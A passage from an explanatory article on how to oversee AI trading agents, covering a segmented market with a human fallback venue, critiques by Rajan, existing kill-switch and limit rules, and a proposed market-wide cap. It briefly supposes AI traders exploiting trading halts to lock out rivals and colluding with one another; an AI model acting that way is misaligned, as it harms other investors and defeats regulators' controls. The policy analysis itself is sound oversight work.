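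Brunnermeier adds that AI traders could learn to exploit halts. They might trigger one to lock out a rival, or prepare positions for when trading resumes. A regulator would also need to know which orders came from AI agents, and trading records don't currently show that. A halt that covered only agents that place orders themselves would still let people sell on a chatbot's advice.

### Separate markets with a human fallback

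Brunnermeier instead proposes dividing the market before anything goes wrong, and compares the design to a ship's watertight compartments. One venue would handle slow, simple orders, and another fast trading dominated by AI. If AI trading broke down, people could keep trading on the slow venue, and the regulator could temporarily let essential trades move there. This would make a kill switch more credible, because turning off the AI venue would no longer close the whole market.

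He bases the proposal on what he calls asymmetric understanding, meaning that AI agents may learn to predict people better than people can predict the agents. If so, regulators couldn't rely on detailed rules for agents whose strategies they can't interpret, and would need simpler protections. A separate venue would also keep human traders in practice, since the skills needed to fall back on human trading could otherwise disappear as firms came to depend on AI.

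Brunnermeier acknowledges that dividing a market has a drawback. A single market brings all buyers and sellers together, so trades move prices less and investors can share risks more widely. Splitting it in two would offer protection in a crisis but make trading more expensive on every normal day. His conference slides list segmentation and circuit breakers with a question mark.

It is also unclear whether the two venues could be kept apart. If a share fell to $90 on the AI venue while it still cost $100 on the human one, anyone allowed to use both could buy on the AI venue and sell on the human one, which would pull the human price down too. Banning such trades would protect the human venue but leave the same share with two prices. Brunnermeier also expects people to hesitate to buy during price moves they don't understand, so the human venue might be short of buyers just when it was needed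 as a fallback.

Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago, who responded to the paper at the conference, doubts that people and machines are the right groups to separate. In his slides, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether the real contest will be between teams that each combine people and AI. Such teams would not clearly belong in either venue. He also suggests that AI might keep buying when people panic, in which case keeping it out of the human venue would remove a source of support.

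Rajan points to tools that regulators already have, such as capital and margin requirements and limits on size and borrowing. Borrowing limits directly reduce the loop gain. In the earlier forced-selling example, funds with assets worth five times their capital owned 10% of the market, which gave a gain of 0.8 and turned a 1% shock into a 5% fall. Limiting them to three times their capital would halve the gain to 0.4, and the same shock would cause a fall of only 1.7%. The rule would work equally well whether a person or an AI agent ran the fund.

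However, raising margin requirements during a crisis would force more selling, so regulators would have to set them in calm times. Rajan concludes that Brunnermeier's proposals need more experience and debate. Saphir, who covered the conference for Reuters, reported that central bankers there were more concerned with more immediate problems.

Brunnermeier also discusses smaller changes, such as batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders and carry them out together at intervals. He recommends these mainly to make collusion between AI traders harder, but they would also reduce the reward for selling a fraction of a second before everyone else. Another option is to require a person's approval for large trades. If approval is rarely needed, agents act alone when it matters most, but people start approving everything when they are asked often. A person can also accept legal responsibility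 for a trade without understanding it well enough to judge it. Breeden likewise considers it unrealistic to have a person check every action.

### Rules already in force

Existing trading rules still apply when a firm replaces a conventional program with a language model. In the United States, brokers that give clients market access must block orders above preset credit or capital limits under SEC Rule 15c3-5. The European Union's RTS 6 requires firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders. US market-wide circuit breakers and Limit Up-Limit Down apply regardless of how a trader reached a decision.

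Published designs for AI trading agents often lack similar protections. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the seven with public code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Most of these releases could not place real orders, so a firm that used one would have to connect it to a broker and could add the limits then. But Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches or ways to report failures for their AI models.

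Even firms that follow these rules can contribute to a cascade, because most of the rules apply to one firm or one order at a time. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, each of the 400 agents held about $30,000 of the stock, and a sale of that size would pass almost any credit check, but together they held $12 million. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026, and a limit on each account would not restrict their combined trading at any one time.

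A market-wide cap on AI trading would require measuring trading across platforms. Kohli proposes that each platform add up its clients' trades and send only the encrypted total to a system that combines it with the others. The supervisor would see a market-wide figure, with a little random noise added to protect individual clients, and could activate the cap when that figure got too high.

In simulations with ten million clients, the cap cut the tail loss by 41% whether it used this noisy figure or the exact one. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days, and the tail loss fell by only 24%. The system would also need every large platform to take part, since agents on a platform outside it could keep selling after the cap had stopped everyone else.
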